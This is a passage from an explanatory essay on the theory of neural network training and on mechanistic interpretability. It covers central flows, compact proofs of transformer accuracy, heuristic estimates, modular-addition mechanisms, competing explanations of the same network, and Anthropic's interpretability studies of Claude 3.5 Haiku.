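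Simon and colleagues compare deducing how networks learn to physics, because weights move in response to slopes much as bodies move in response to forces. They compare mechanistic interpretability, which tries to recover the algorithm a trained network carries out, to biology, and the study of networks' behaviour to psychology. They hope that people will understand a network's mechanisms by asking how training formed them, as biologists understand organs by asking how they evolved.

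The comparison has limits. *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, a sympathetic commentary by a researcher in the area, points out that physicists usually found special cases before the general law, whereas people who train networks know the basic equations from the start because they wrote them. They lack simple consequences of those equations. Simon and colleagues likewise say that the obstacle is complexity, not opacity, although on Humphreys's definition enough complexity makes a process opaque.

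### A prediction about oscillating weights

One deduction has held up in a test on networks more realistic than the linear ones. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) studied a puzzle about gradient descent. The loss can be pictured as a valley, with the sharpness S being the curvature of its walls. If the curvature is constant, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the weight's distance from the valley floor by 1 − ηS. At a learning rate of 0.01 and a sharpness of 150, this factor is −0.5, so the weight jumps across the floor at each step but lands closer to it. At a sharpness of 250, the factor is −1.5, and each jump takes the weight farther away. The jumps grow whenever the sharpness exceeds 2/η, which is 200 here.

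In practice, the sharpness often rises above 2/η, where η is the learning rate, although traditional theory explained successful training by assuming that it stays below. Cohen and colleagues trained an image network with a learning rate of 0.01, which makes 2/η equal to 200. After about 2,900 steps, the sharpness rose to 200, the weights began to swing back and forth, and the loss went up. Then the sharpness dropped below 200 and the swings died down, without anyone changing the settings. Similar events recurred for the rest of the run, while the loss fell in the long term.

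Damian and others had already found the reason. At a distance x from the valley floor, the slope contains an extra term, ½x² times the slope of the sharpness. A step against the slope therefore also moves the weights towards a region where the valley is less sharp. This effect grows with the square of x, so it is negligible until the swings become large, and then it quickly brings them under control.

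The swings are hard to predict, but Cohen and colleagues wanted only the average path. Over time the movements to either side of the valley cancel, but the effect of x² remains because x² is never negative. They replaced x² with its average and set that average to the one value that would hold the sharpness at 2/η. This gave an equation for a smooth path, which they call the central flow. When they calculated this path and compared it with actual training, the weights stayed close to it, while the usual smooth approximation, which ignores the swings, drifted away. The equation also predicted the average size of the swings, and on several kinds of network it matched the smoothed loss curve.

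The argument is informal, and one of its premises comes from observation. Cohen and colleagues had seen that the sharpness levels off at 2/η and built this into the equation. They don't explain why the sharpness rises. They also used all the training data in every step, while engineers normally use a small random batch. Calculating the central flow requires the slopes of the same network's loss along the way, so it isn't a shortcut. But it does explain why training can succeed when the older theory predicted failure, and the cause it gives is the swings.

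### Objections to learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues argue that powerful networks are recent and give theorists much more to measure, in reply to the objection that researchers have looked for such a theory for decades without success. They concede that current theory deals with very primitive objects compared with large language networks, and that building up to those networks will take a long time. They expect theories of small parts of the process to be useful in the meantime. Their best example is μP, a rule for adjusting the learning rate and other settings to the width of a network. It lets engineers find good settings on a small network and use them on a large one.

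*Quick Paper Review*, an online response to the paper, accepts that some theory of this kind will exist but doubts that it will be broad or useful. According to the reviewer, the field has mostly derived results that people already knew from experiments, and engineers working on language networks say that academic theory hasn't helped them. The reviewer treats μP as the main exception, but adds that people could have found it by experiment or with toy models.

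Deriving a known result can still explain it, as Hempel and Oppenheim held, but it is weaker evidence for the theory than predicting a new one, because a theorist who knows the answer can adjust the assumptions until they yield it. The reviewer is therefore right to ask for new predictions. The objection about toy models is weaker, because much of learning mechanics consists of deriving general lessons from toy models such as the two-weight network.

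A commenter on the review argued instead that if sophisticated theories of learning explain so little about the best language networks, the explanation probably lies in the structure of the data. The reviewer replied that a rock can't generalise from any amount of data, so the learner must matter too. The mail filter supports the reviewer, because it learned different rules from the same five labelled messages when its starting weights differed. Simon and colleagues want a theory of data as well as a theory of learning, though *Thoughts on learning mechanics* reports not having found a satisfying one for data so far.

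The reviewer's most important point is that learning mechanics doesn't try to recover the algorithm a particular network has learned, so nobody could use it to audit that network. Simon and colleagues leave recovering the algorithm to mechanistic interpretability. A guarantee about one network's performance has to start from that network's weights.

### Proving how accurate a network is

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to prove such guarantees for small transformers. They trained 151 networks, differing only in their random seeds, to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92 per cent of all possible inputs.

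Each network has a single attention head, which gives each number in the list a share of attention and mixes information from the numbers in those proportions. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number 1 smaller. In the list 62, 62, 62, 63, the 63 therefore gets 53 per cent of the attention, even though there are three 62s. The network then copies what it attends to, so 63 receives the highest score. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

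Each proof has two parts. The first is a general argument that a certain calculation gives a lower bound on the accuracy of any network with this layout. The second is a record of that calculation on the network's actual weights. The calculation makes up almost all of the proof's length, so the researchers measured length by counting arithmetic operations.

The most obvious way to prove a bound on the network's accuracy is to run it on every list. The bound then equals the true accuracy. A computer can do this because there are only 64⁴ lists, or about 16.8 million. With lists of ten numbers, there would be more than a billion billion, which makes this method impractical.

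A second proof uses the network's structure to avoid checking most of the lists. It only checks lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. For the list 10, 63, 40, 5, if the network gives 63 whenever the other places hold only 10s, only 40s, or copies of 63 and 5, then it also gives 63 for the mixture. This is because attention forms a weighted average, and a mixture of 10s and 40s can't pull the result farther from 63 than the more harmful of the two could alone. The number of cases grows with the cube of the number of possible values, and the length of the list contributes only a much smaller factor.

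The remaining 100 of the 102 proof strategies are variants of a faster proof, which also uses the fact that attention depends almost entirely on the size of a number. These are average results for the 151 networks:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Every list | about 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Lists with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
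| A faster proof using more of the mechanism | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same without a method for combining worst cases | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and loses less than five percentage points of accuracy. Faster variants lose much more, and some guarantee only about three correct lists in a million.

Testing would give a better estimate of the accuracy than most of these proofs. A random sample of 10,000 lists would usually come within 0.06 percentage points of the true figure. But it would not show whether the network is right on any particular list outside the sample. The second proof shows this for 95.3 per cent of all lists, without anyone having to run the network on most of them. It gives the kind of reason Flint wanted in his sorting example for trusting a network on untested inputs, though only for a task with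 an exact definition.

### Short proofs and understanding

As with the short argument about 13 people and 12 months, someone has to notice what matters before writing the shorter proofs. Gross and colleagues tried to measure this by counting, for each proof, how many numbers a person would still need to describe the network's behaviour completely, assuming that the proof's claims about the network's structure hold. Checking every list leaves about a billion numbers, 64 scores for each of 16.8 million lists. The second proof leaves about 16,000, and the faster ones leave between about 4,000 and 8,000.

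They also found that an inaccurate account of the mechanism weakens the bound. Some of the faster proofs treat attention as if it depended only on the size of each number. Proofs of the same length tended to give stronger bounds for networks where this assumption was closer to the truth.

This suggests that short proofs need understanding, but the evidence comes from one task and from strategies that the researchers designed themselves. They understood the networks before they wrote the proofs, and they say the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights. A proof can still help check an explanation, because a proof based on an explanation that leaves out something important will either fail or give a poor bound.

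### How small errors add up

Where a proof leaves out a detail, it must assume the worst case. Suppose a score is the sum of two terms. The first is 10 if the largest number is even and −10 if it is odd, and the second is the negative of the first, so the sum is always 0. Taking the worst case of each term separately gives −20, because it treats the largest number as odd in one term and even in the other. Gross and colleagues narrowed such gaps between the bound and the true value by moving the average effect of the shared quantity from one term into the other before taking the worst cases. This method, the one missing from the last row of the table, doubled the guaranteed accuracy.

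Simplifying the network only helps where people know how the terms are related. The part of attention that depends on a number's size is about 620 times as strong as the next largest part, so ignoring the rest causes little error in practice. But the network computes attention by multiplying several tables of weights, and when the researchers simplified each table separately, they had to assume that the small errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful.

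For example, 100 errors of 0.01 each add up to 1 if they all have the same sign, but typically to only about 0.1 if their signs are random. Proving that the total is small would require showing why the errors don't all have the same sign, and there may be no short reason. Gross and colleagues call these errors structureless and suspect that they will be a problem for networks with many layers, where errors have more chances to build up.

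The networks in these proofs were also tiny. Judging by the sizes of their tables, each had 8,320 weights, about twice as many as Karpathy's, while GPT-2 has nearly 200,000 times as many. They had one layer of attention and none of the layers of ordinary neurons that language networks contain. One proof's running time grows with the cube of the number of possible inputs at each position, so it would take almost 500 million times as long with 50,000 possible words in place of 64 numbers. A later team that included Gross obtained similar proofs for small networks trained on the multiplication tables of mathematical groups, and the bounds helped the team compare rival accounts of the mechanism. Those tasks are also exact and have a limited set of inputs. To prove anything about a network's performance on ordinary text, someone would also have to state exactly which inputs it will receive and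 how often. In 2026, Simon and colleagues still described research on networks' mechanisms as largely qualitative, so such guarantees were far from routine.

### Estimates without proof

Gross and colleagues suggest studying the typical case instead of the worst case. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation that funded their work, has pursued this idea as "heuristic arguments". In 2022, Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed basing such arguments on the presumption that quantities are independent until someone points out a connection. For the 100 errors, this presumption would give an estimated total of about 0.1. If someone then showed that the errors in two layers tend to have the same sign, the estimate would go up. Unlike a proof, which stays valid whatever people learn later, a heuristic argument can be reasonable and still turn out to be wrong.

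Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) tested a method of this kind in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a network of ordinary neurons, each of which feeds into every neuron in the next layer. They used the method to estimate a network's average output over random inputs. People normally do this by sampling, or running the network on many inputs and averaging the results.

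The average output of a simple neuron can be calculated without sampling inputs. Suppose a neuron has weights 3 and 4, and outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Its two inputs are independent and follow the standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The weighted sum then follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the neuron's average output is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. An estimate from 10,000 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.03.

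In later layers, the sums no longer follow an exact bell curve, and they are correlated because they come from the same inputs. Wu and colleagues therefore pass a summary of the distribution from layer to layer. It contains the averages, the variances and the correlations between pairs of neurons. For greater accuracy, it also includes higher cumulants, which measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. The method ignores detail beyond a chosen level, and including more requires more computation.

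They proved that for a fixed number of layers and a sufficiently small error, the best version needs less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof assumes neurons with a polynomial response. The experiments used the more common kind of neuron in the example above, in networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each. The method outperformed sampling there over a very wide range of amounts of computation, in some cases by a factor of more than 100.

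The method's advantage was greater for rare events. If a network does something only once in a million inputs, sampling needs about a million runs to see it once, while a calculation from the distribution can estimate the probability in its tail. Wu and colleagues hope that developers could eventually use such estimates in training to make catastrophic failures much less likely. As a first step, they used their method to train one network to imitate another without running either on samples.

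That hope depends on trained networks, which are very different from the networks with random, untrained weights that they mainly studied. The method ignores most connections between neurons, which suits random weights, but training adjusts all the weights together and can create connections that matter, as in the networks that find the largest number. The method also gets worse with more layers. Its proven accuracy is an average over random choices of weights, so a particular network could be an exception. People can check the estimate for common events by sampling, but sampling is too slow for the rarest failures. For those, they would have to rely on the method's record with more common events or on knowledge of what the particular network computes.

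## Finding the algorithm inside a trained network

The weights and layout of a large network make up a complete algorithm, but nobody can follow it. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find a shorter algorithm that describes what the large one does in terms people understand. Researchers usually start with the network's behaviour, which they can observe by running it as often as they like, and search for an algorithm that accounts for it.

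This second search resembles training but has more evidence to go on. A learning algorithm compares outputs with labels. A researcher can also record the activity of every neuron, change it in the middle of a run, and see what happens to the output. The work goes round a loop:

1. Run the network on many inputs and look for patterns in its weights and activity.
2. Propose an algorithm, and say which parts of the network carry out which steps.
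3. Work out how the output should change if one of those parts were altered.
4. Alter the part, for example by setting its activity to zero or by copying in its activity from another run.
5. Compare the result with the prediction, and revise the proposal if they disagree.

The third step is a deduction, and the others are mostly exploration. There is no set method for the second step, so researchers guess based on what they noticed in the first.

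### Adding by rotation

The best-studied example is modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, the modulus. A clock uses a modulus of 12, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113. The training data contained 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, and the network eventually got nearly all the others right too. The researchers found that activity inside the network rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers increased. Movement around a circle produces such waves, so they proposed that the network places each number on a circle and adds by rotating.

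With a modulus of 12, each number gets 30 degrees. So 9 lies at 270 degrees and 5 at 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60, and 60 degrees is the position of 2. The network holds each position as two coordinates, the cosine and sine of the angle, which are (0, −1) for 9 and about (−0.87, 0.5) for 5. If a and b now stand for the two angles, trigonometry gives the coordinates of their sum:

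cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

This is the point at 60 degrees. Each possible answer then gets a score, the cosine of the angle between its position and this point. The number 2 gets a score of 1, its neighbours (1 and 3) get 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, gets −1.

Minor errors could overturn a lead of 0.13. Repeating the calculation on other circles, where the numbers are spaced further apart, can widen it. If each number is 150 degrees further round than the last, 1 and 3 lie far from 2 and score −0.87. Adding the scores from both circles gives 2 a total of 2 and its neighbours 0. The next highest totals belong to 0 and 4, which have 1 each. Nanda and colleagues' network used five such circles, each with its own frequency, which is the number of times the numbers 0 to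 112 go round it.

### Testing the rotation account

The waves could have been a by-product of something else, so Nanda and colleagues removed frequencies from the network's output scores and measured the effect. If their account was right, performance should depend on the five frequencies and not on the rest. Removing any one of the five made the loss much worse. Removing everything else reduced the loss by 70 per cent, so the network's activity at other frequencies had been making its predictions worse.

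The researchers also replaced the activity of 433 of the 512 neurons in one layer with values from simple wave formulas. They didn't replace the other 79, which fitted the formulas less well. The loss rose by 3 per cent and the accuracy didn't change.

The account also helped explain grokking, in which a network succeeds on new examples long after it has learned its training examples. This network got its training pairs right early on but failed on new pairs until, after roughly 10,000 passes through the data, it rather suddenly succeeded. Nanda and colleagues measured how well earlier versions of the network did with only the frequencies used by the algorithm, and how well they did without them. They needed an idea of the algorithm first to know which frequencies to test. They found that the rotation method had been developing gradually since about pass 1,400. The sudden improvement came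 later, while weight decay, a part of the training procedure that shrinks weights, was removing the memorised answers.

### Adding by averaging

Later in 2023, Zhong, Liu and colleagues reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* that a very similar network added in a different way. The rotation method, which they called the Clock, has to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other, and a transformer can do this with its attention heads. One of their networks learned to add with a modulus of 59 even though its attention was fixed at a constant value.

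They proposed that this network finds the midpoint between the two positions. For 9 and 5 on the 12-hour circle, the midpoint is (−0.43, −0.25), which is halfway from the centre to the edge, at 210 degrees. The midpoint of 0 and 2 lies at 30 degrees, and that of 6 and 8 at 210. These pairs all add up to 2 on the clock, and their midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, and the areas around the lines look like slices, hence the name Pizza. Doubling the midpoint's angle gives the angle of the answer. Twice 30 is 60, and twice 210 is 420, which is 60 again after a full turn. Ordinary neurons can approximate this doubling with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t.

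On a single circle, the Pizza method cannot add two numbers that lie opposite each other, but the Clock can. The midpoint of 10 and 4 is the centre of the circle, which is on every line. The midpoint of 11 and 5 is also the centre, although their sum is different. The Clock gives the right answer the same score for every pair. The Pizza multiplies that score by |cos(d/2)|, where d is the angle between the two numbers. The factor is 1 for 1 + 1, 0.5 for 9 + 5 and 0 for 10 + 4.

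The Clock and Pizza proposals predict different outputs when a network has only one circle to work with. Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from each of two networks. Accuracy fell to zero for pairs at certain distances in the network with constant attention, while it did not depend on distance in the network with ordinary attention. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the constant-attention network's scores, and the Clock formula for about 75 per cent. The constant-attention network had made up for its weakness by using several circles. It was right on 32.8 per cent of pairs with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three.

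When the researchers trained networks with intermediate strengths of attention, they found a fairly sharp change from Pizza to Clock. Many networks used neither algorithm. By the researchers' strict measure, only about a third of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles.

### One algorithm or several

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one strategy, related to the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, to add 9 and 5 with a modulus of 12, one can work with the remainders after division by 3 and by 4. These are 0 and 1 for 9, and 2 and 1 for 5, so they are 2 and 2 for the sum. The only number from 0 to 11 with both remainders is 2, so that is the answer.

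This exact method needs a modulus with suitable factors, and 59 and 113 are prime. McCracken and colleagues argue that the networks use a looser method. Each frequency raises the scores of a group of numbers close together on its circle, and only the right answer is in the group on every circle. From this they derive a formula for how many frequencies a network needs. For a modulus of 113, four frequencies chosen at random are enough to give at least an even chance that the right answer beats every other answer by a tenth of the highest possible score. A modulus a hundred times as large needs only eight. In trained networks, the number of frequencies also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

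In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) re-examined two networks that Zhong and colleagues had released, one of each kind. In both, the combined inputs to a group of first-layer neurons formed the disc of midpoints that the Pizza method predicts. They then trained 703 networks of each of four designs. The constant-attention and ordinary-attention designs were almost indistinguishable in which input pairs most activated their neurons. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

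Part of this disagreement is about what counts as the same algorithm. Much of Zhong and colleagues' evidence concerns the final scores, and the newer evidence mostly concerns the first layer, so two networks could begin alike and still differ later. The remainder strategy is also more abstract than either the Clock or the Pizza. It covers more networks, but predicting whether a network will have trouble with opposite numbers requires details it leaves out.

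He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, added a deductive account of how such networks come about. They studied a simpler network of 512 neurons with a modulus of 23. Each neuron ends up with one frequency and a phase φ, which is the point on the circle where its wave starts. In the version that is easiest to analyse, a neuron adds the waves for its two inputs and squares the result:

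(cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ))²

Here a and b are the input numbers, and w is the angle per number. Multiplying out the square gives one useful term, cos(w(a + b) + 2φ), and several unwanted ones. The neuron's output weights follow a wave with phase 2φ, which matches the useful term. No single neuron is reliable, but many neurons together are reliable when their phases are spread evenly round the circle, because most of the unwanted terms cancel. The answer a + b then gets twice as much support as 2a or 2b, the two strongest alternatives. For 9 + 5, this means 14 gets more support than 18 or 10.

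He and colleagues also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that the frequencies compete within each neuron during training, and that the one that starts out strongest and with its phases best aligned comes to dominate. Researchers had found the waves by exploring trained networks years before anyone could derive them from the learning algorithm.

### Thousands of explanations for one network

Researchers who study modular addition at least agree that waves matter. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests of an explanation are strict enough to rule out all but one. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and assumptions determine its value, and the paper applied this idea to explanations.

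The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One algorithm for this is "at least one input is 1, but not both". Another is "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The two algorithms always give the same output, but their intermediate results differ. The network was small enough for a computer to go through the candidate explanations, which the researchers did in two ways.

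They began with the parts of the network, testing every circuit, meaning every subset of neurons and connections that leads from input to output. They found 85 circuits that computed the right answers on their own. For each one, they listed every way to interpret its neurons as logical operations that was consistent with the neurons' activity. This produced 45,543 interpretations, an average of about 536 per circuit.

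The researchers also started from the algorithms, looked for neurons that might carry them out, and tested each match by intervening on the network. Suppose a neuron is meant to hold the intermediate result "both inputs are 1". They run the network on the inputs 1 and 1, record the neuron's activity, and copy it into a run on the inputs 0 and 1. In the first algorithm, "at least one" and "both" would now be true, so the output should change from 1 to 0. An explanation passes if every such swap has the predicted effect. The researchers tested only two algorithms and found 159 ways of matching them to the network that passed, including some for each algorithm.

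As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they began with algorithms. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because less of the network was unused. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

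Underdetermination therefore remains a problem, as it was with the five labelled messages, even when people can see every weight. A researcher who stops after finding one algorithm that passes the tests has a possible account of the network, but doesn't yet know whether it is the right one. Some explanations are still better than others, because a great many candidates failed the tests.

The task was also unusually simple, with four input combinations and one output. The network of Nanda and colleagues produces 113 scores for each of 12,769 pairs, so a false wave formula has many more outputs it could fail to match. This is a reason to expect fewer rival explanations on richer tasks, but the dispute over the Clock suggests that some will remain. Méloux and colleagues accept that large networks may behave differently, and ask anyone who thinks the problem disappears in them to show why.

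### Excluding rivals and living with them

More demanding tests can exclude some rival explanations. Drori, for example, could reject his misleading circuits for pronouns by comparing them with the complete network on new sentences. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it omits and to justify omitting them. They doubt that preferring simpler explanations would be enough, since a rival can be a completely different algorithm with just one more neuron.

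Interventions can also give misleading results, because they can put neurons into states that never occur in normal operation and so activate a pathway that is usually dormant. The output then changes as predicted, even though the network doesn't normally work that way. Researchers argued over this problem in 2023 and 2024. Defenders of the disputed method replied that its explanations still allowed people to predict and control the network.

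Their reply is good enough for an engineer who wants to change an output and can check that the change worked. In physics, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian forms of mechanics describe the world differently but always give the same predictions, so a physicist can use whichever is convenient. An auditor who wants to know what a network will do in untested situations is in a harder position, because two explanations may give the same predictions for every tested case and different ones for the next, as the prize rule and the link rule did.

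### The dispute over group operations

Researchers have disagreed about how networks that learned group operations work, and proofs offer a way to compare their explanations. A group is a collection of actions in which doing one action after another always has the same effect as a single action in the collection, and every action can be undone. The whole-hour turns of a clock hand form a group, as do the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Given two rearrangements, the network must name the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing both in order.

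Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda argued in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) that networks do this by turning each action into a matrix, a table of numbers that describes how to move points in space, and combining the matrices. This generalises the rotation method. Dashiell Stander and others studied the same kind of network in 2024 and thought instead that it sorts the actions into families, called cosets, and narrows down the answer by working out which cosets contain it.

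Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found a structure that both sides had missed. For example, if four objects sit at the corners of a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces, each rearrangement of the objects is a rotation or reflection that moves corners onto corners. A matrix can describe this movement, and so can a list of which corner goes where. The researchers found sets of points like these corners in the networks' weights, and concluded that each earlier account had captured part of the mechanism.

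They then turned the explanations into compact proofs, the method that Gross and colleagues had used on networks that find the largest of four numbers. A checking program receives the weights and an explanation, and builds an idealised network that works as the explanation describes. It calculates how far ahead the right answer is in the idealised network, and how much the real network could differ. If the right answer leads by 5 points and the difference could reduce the lead by at most 3, the real network must also be right. The program doesn't assume the explanation is correct, so even a false one can't produce a guarantee higher than the network's true accuracy.

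For networks trained on five objects, the proofs ran three times as fast as checking every pair, and they guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 per cent of the networks. Wu and colleagues could not obtain any useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. This is good evidence that their account is more complete, but they also wrote the proofs for the earlier explanations, and someone else might have found better ones. For the remaining 55 per cent of networks, the weaker bound doesn't show whether the account leaves something out or the proof's worst-case assumptions make the bound too loose.

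### Explanatory virtues

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) opens with the same dispute as an example. Jaburi had also worked on the proofs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a general list of explanatory virtues, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true, drawn from four traditions in the philosophy of science.

Accuracy, a criterion from the Bayesian tradition, which measures belief by probability, is the probability that an explanation gives to the observations. Co-explanation is the part of accuracy that comes from connecting observations. Suppose two neurons are each active on half of all inputs, and both are active on the input observed. An explanation that treats them as unrelated gives this a probability of ½ × ½ = ¼. An explanation in which both respond to the same wave gives it ½. The two explanations do equally well on each neuron separately, but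 the second also explains why the neurons are active together.

Thomas Kuhn's criteria for choosing between scientific theories add consistency, simplicity and fruitfulness. Here, an explanation is fruitful if it succeeds with observations that people make only after they have it. The rotation account was fruitful because it revealed gradual progress behind the sudden improvement in training. The demands that an explanation make testable predictions and be hard to vary come from Karl Popper and David Deutsch. Someone could rescue a failed account of modular addition by adding "except for 9 + 5", but each exception makes the account more complicated. To score an explanation, Ayonrinde and Jaburi subtract its complexity from the logarithm of its accuracy. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would raise the score. The last virtue, appeal to general laws, comes from Hempel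 and Oppenheim, although Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't insist that an explanation be a deduction.

They use this list to compare four methods of interpreting networks, and find compact proofs promising because these take many of the virtues into account. They think researchers neglect simplicity, unification and general principles.

The list makes it easier to say what is wrong with an explanation, but it can't settle every dispute. Two explanations may each be better in some respect, and the list gives no way to weigh, say, simplicity against fruitfulness. Simplicity can also mean fewer parts, a shorter description or a shorter program, and these measures may rank explanations differently. It is also unclear whether simpler explanations are more likely to be true in this field. Gradient descent favours low loss, so a network's real method may be messier than the simplest account that fits it.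 Weight decay favours small weights, but a network with small weights need not use a method that people find simple.

### Surrogates that match only the outputs

To make a surrogate for a network, people usually run the network on many inputs, record its outputs, and train a readable model, such as a small decision tree, on those pairs. They then test how often the surrogate and the network agree on new inputs. This takes much less work than tracing circuits, and people can do it without seeing the network's weights.

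A surrogate can agree closely with a network without working the same way. For addition with a modulus of 113, a surrogate could add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more. This rule gives the same output as the network of Nanda and colleagues wherever that network is right. But the rule doesn't use circles, so nobody could use it to work out what removing a frequency would do, or why the network once failed on pairs it hadn't seen.

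A surrogate can also be wrong about which features of the input matter. Suppose a mail filter follows the prize rule, and nearly every message in the user's mail with the word "prize" also contains a link. A decision tree trained on the filter's outputs might check for the link instead and still agree with the filter almost every time. A user who trusted the tree would expect a message with the word "prize" to get through if its link were removed, but the filter would still stop it. Testing the tree on more of the same mail would rarely reveal the error, so one has to write messages that contain the word or a link but not both.

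Surrogates are still useful for summarising what a network does on familiar inputs, which may be all that its owner needs.

### Two findings about large language networks

For large language networks, researchers combine surrogates with interventions. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied the company's language network Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in 2024. Its individual neurons are hard to read because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a surrogate for some of its layers, made of units called features that more often correspond to a recognisable idea. They traced which features influenced which others on the way to a particular output.

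One of their examples asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and the network answers "Austin". Features for Texas become active before it answers, which suggests that the network first identifies the state and then its capital. This hypothesis came from the substitute, so the researchers tested it in the original network by replacing the activity for Texas with activity for California. The answer changed to "Sacramento", which shows that the intermediate step affects the answer. They also found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the intermediate step is only part of the mechanism.

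Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they think they captured only a small fraction of what the network was doing. Because they chose the prompts, the figure doesn't measure how much of the network's behaviour people can explain in general.

In October 2025, Wes Gurnee and colleagues, also at Anthropic, examined a single skill of the same network more closely. In text with lines of fixed width, the network has to predict line breaks without being told the width or how many characters it has already written. Its activity moves along a curve as the number of characters in the line increases. Attention heads rotate this curve so that the network can compare the count with the line width, much as the small networks compared positions on a circle. When the researchers changed the activity that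 represented the count, the predicted line breaks changed too. They also found short strings of characters that disrupted the counting. This is an unusually detailed account of a mechanism in a large network, but it covers one narrow skill, and the network has many others that nobody has traced in this way.
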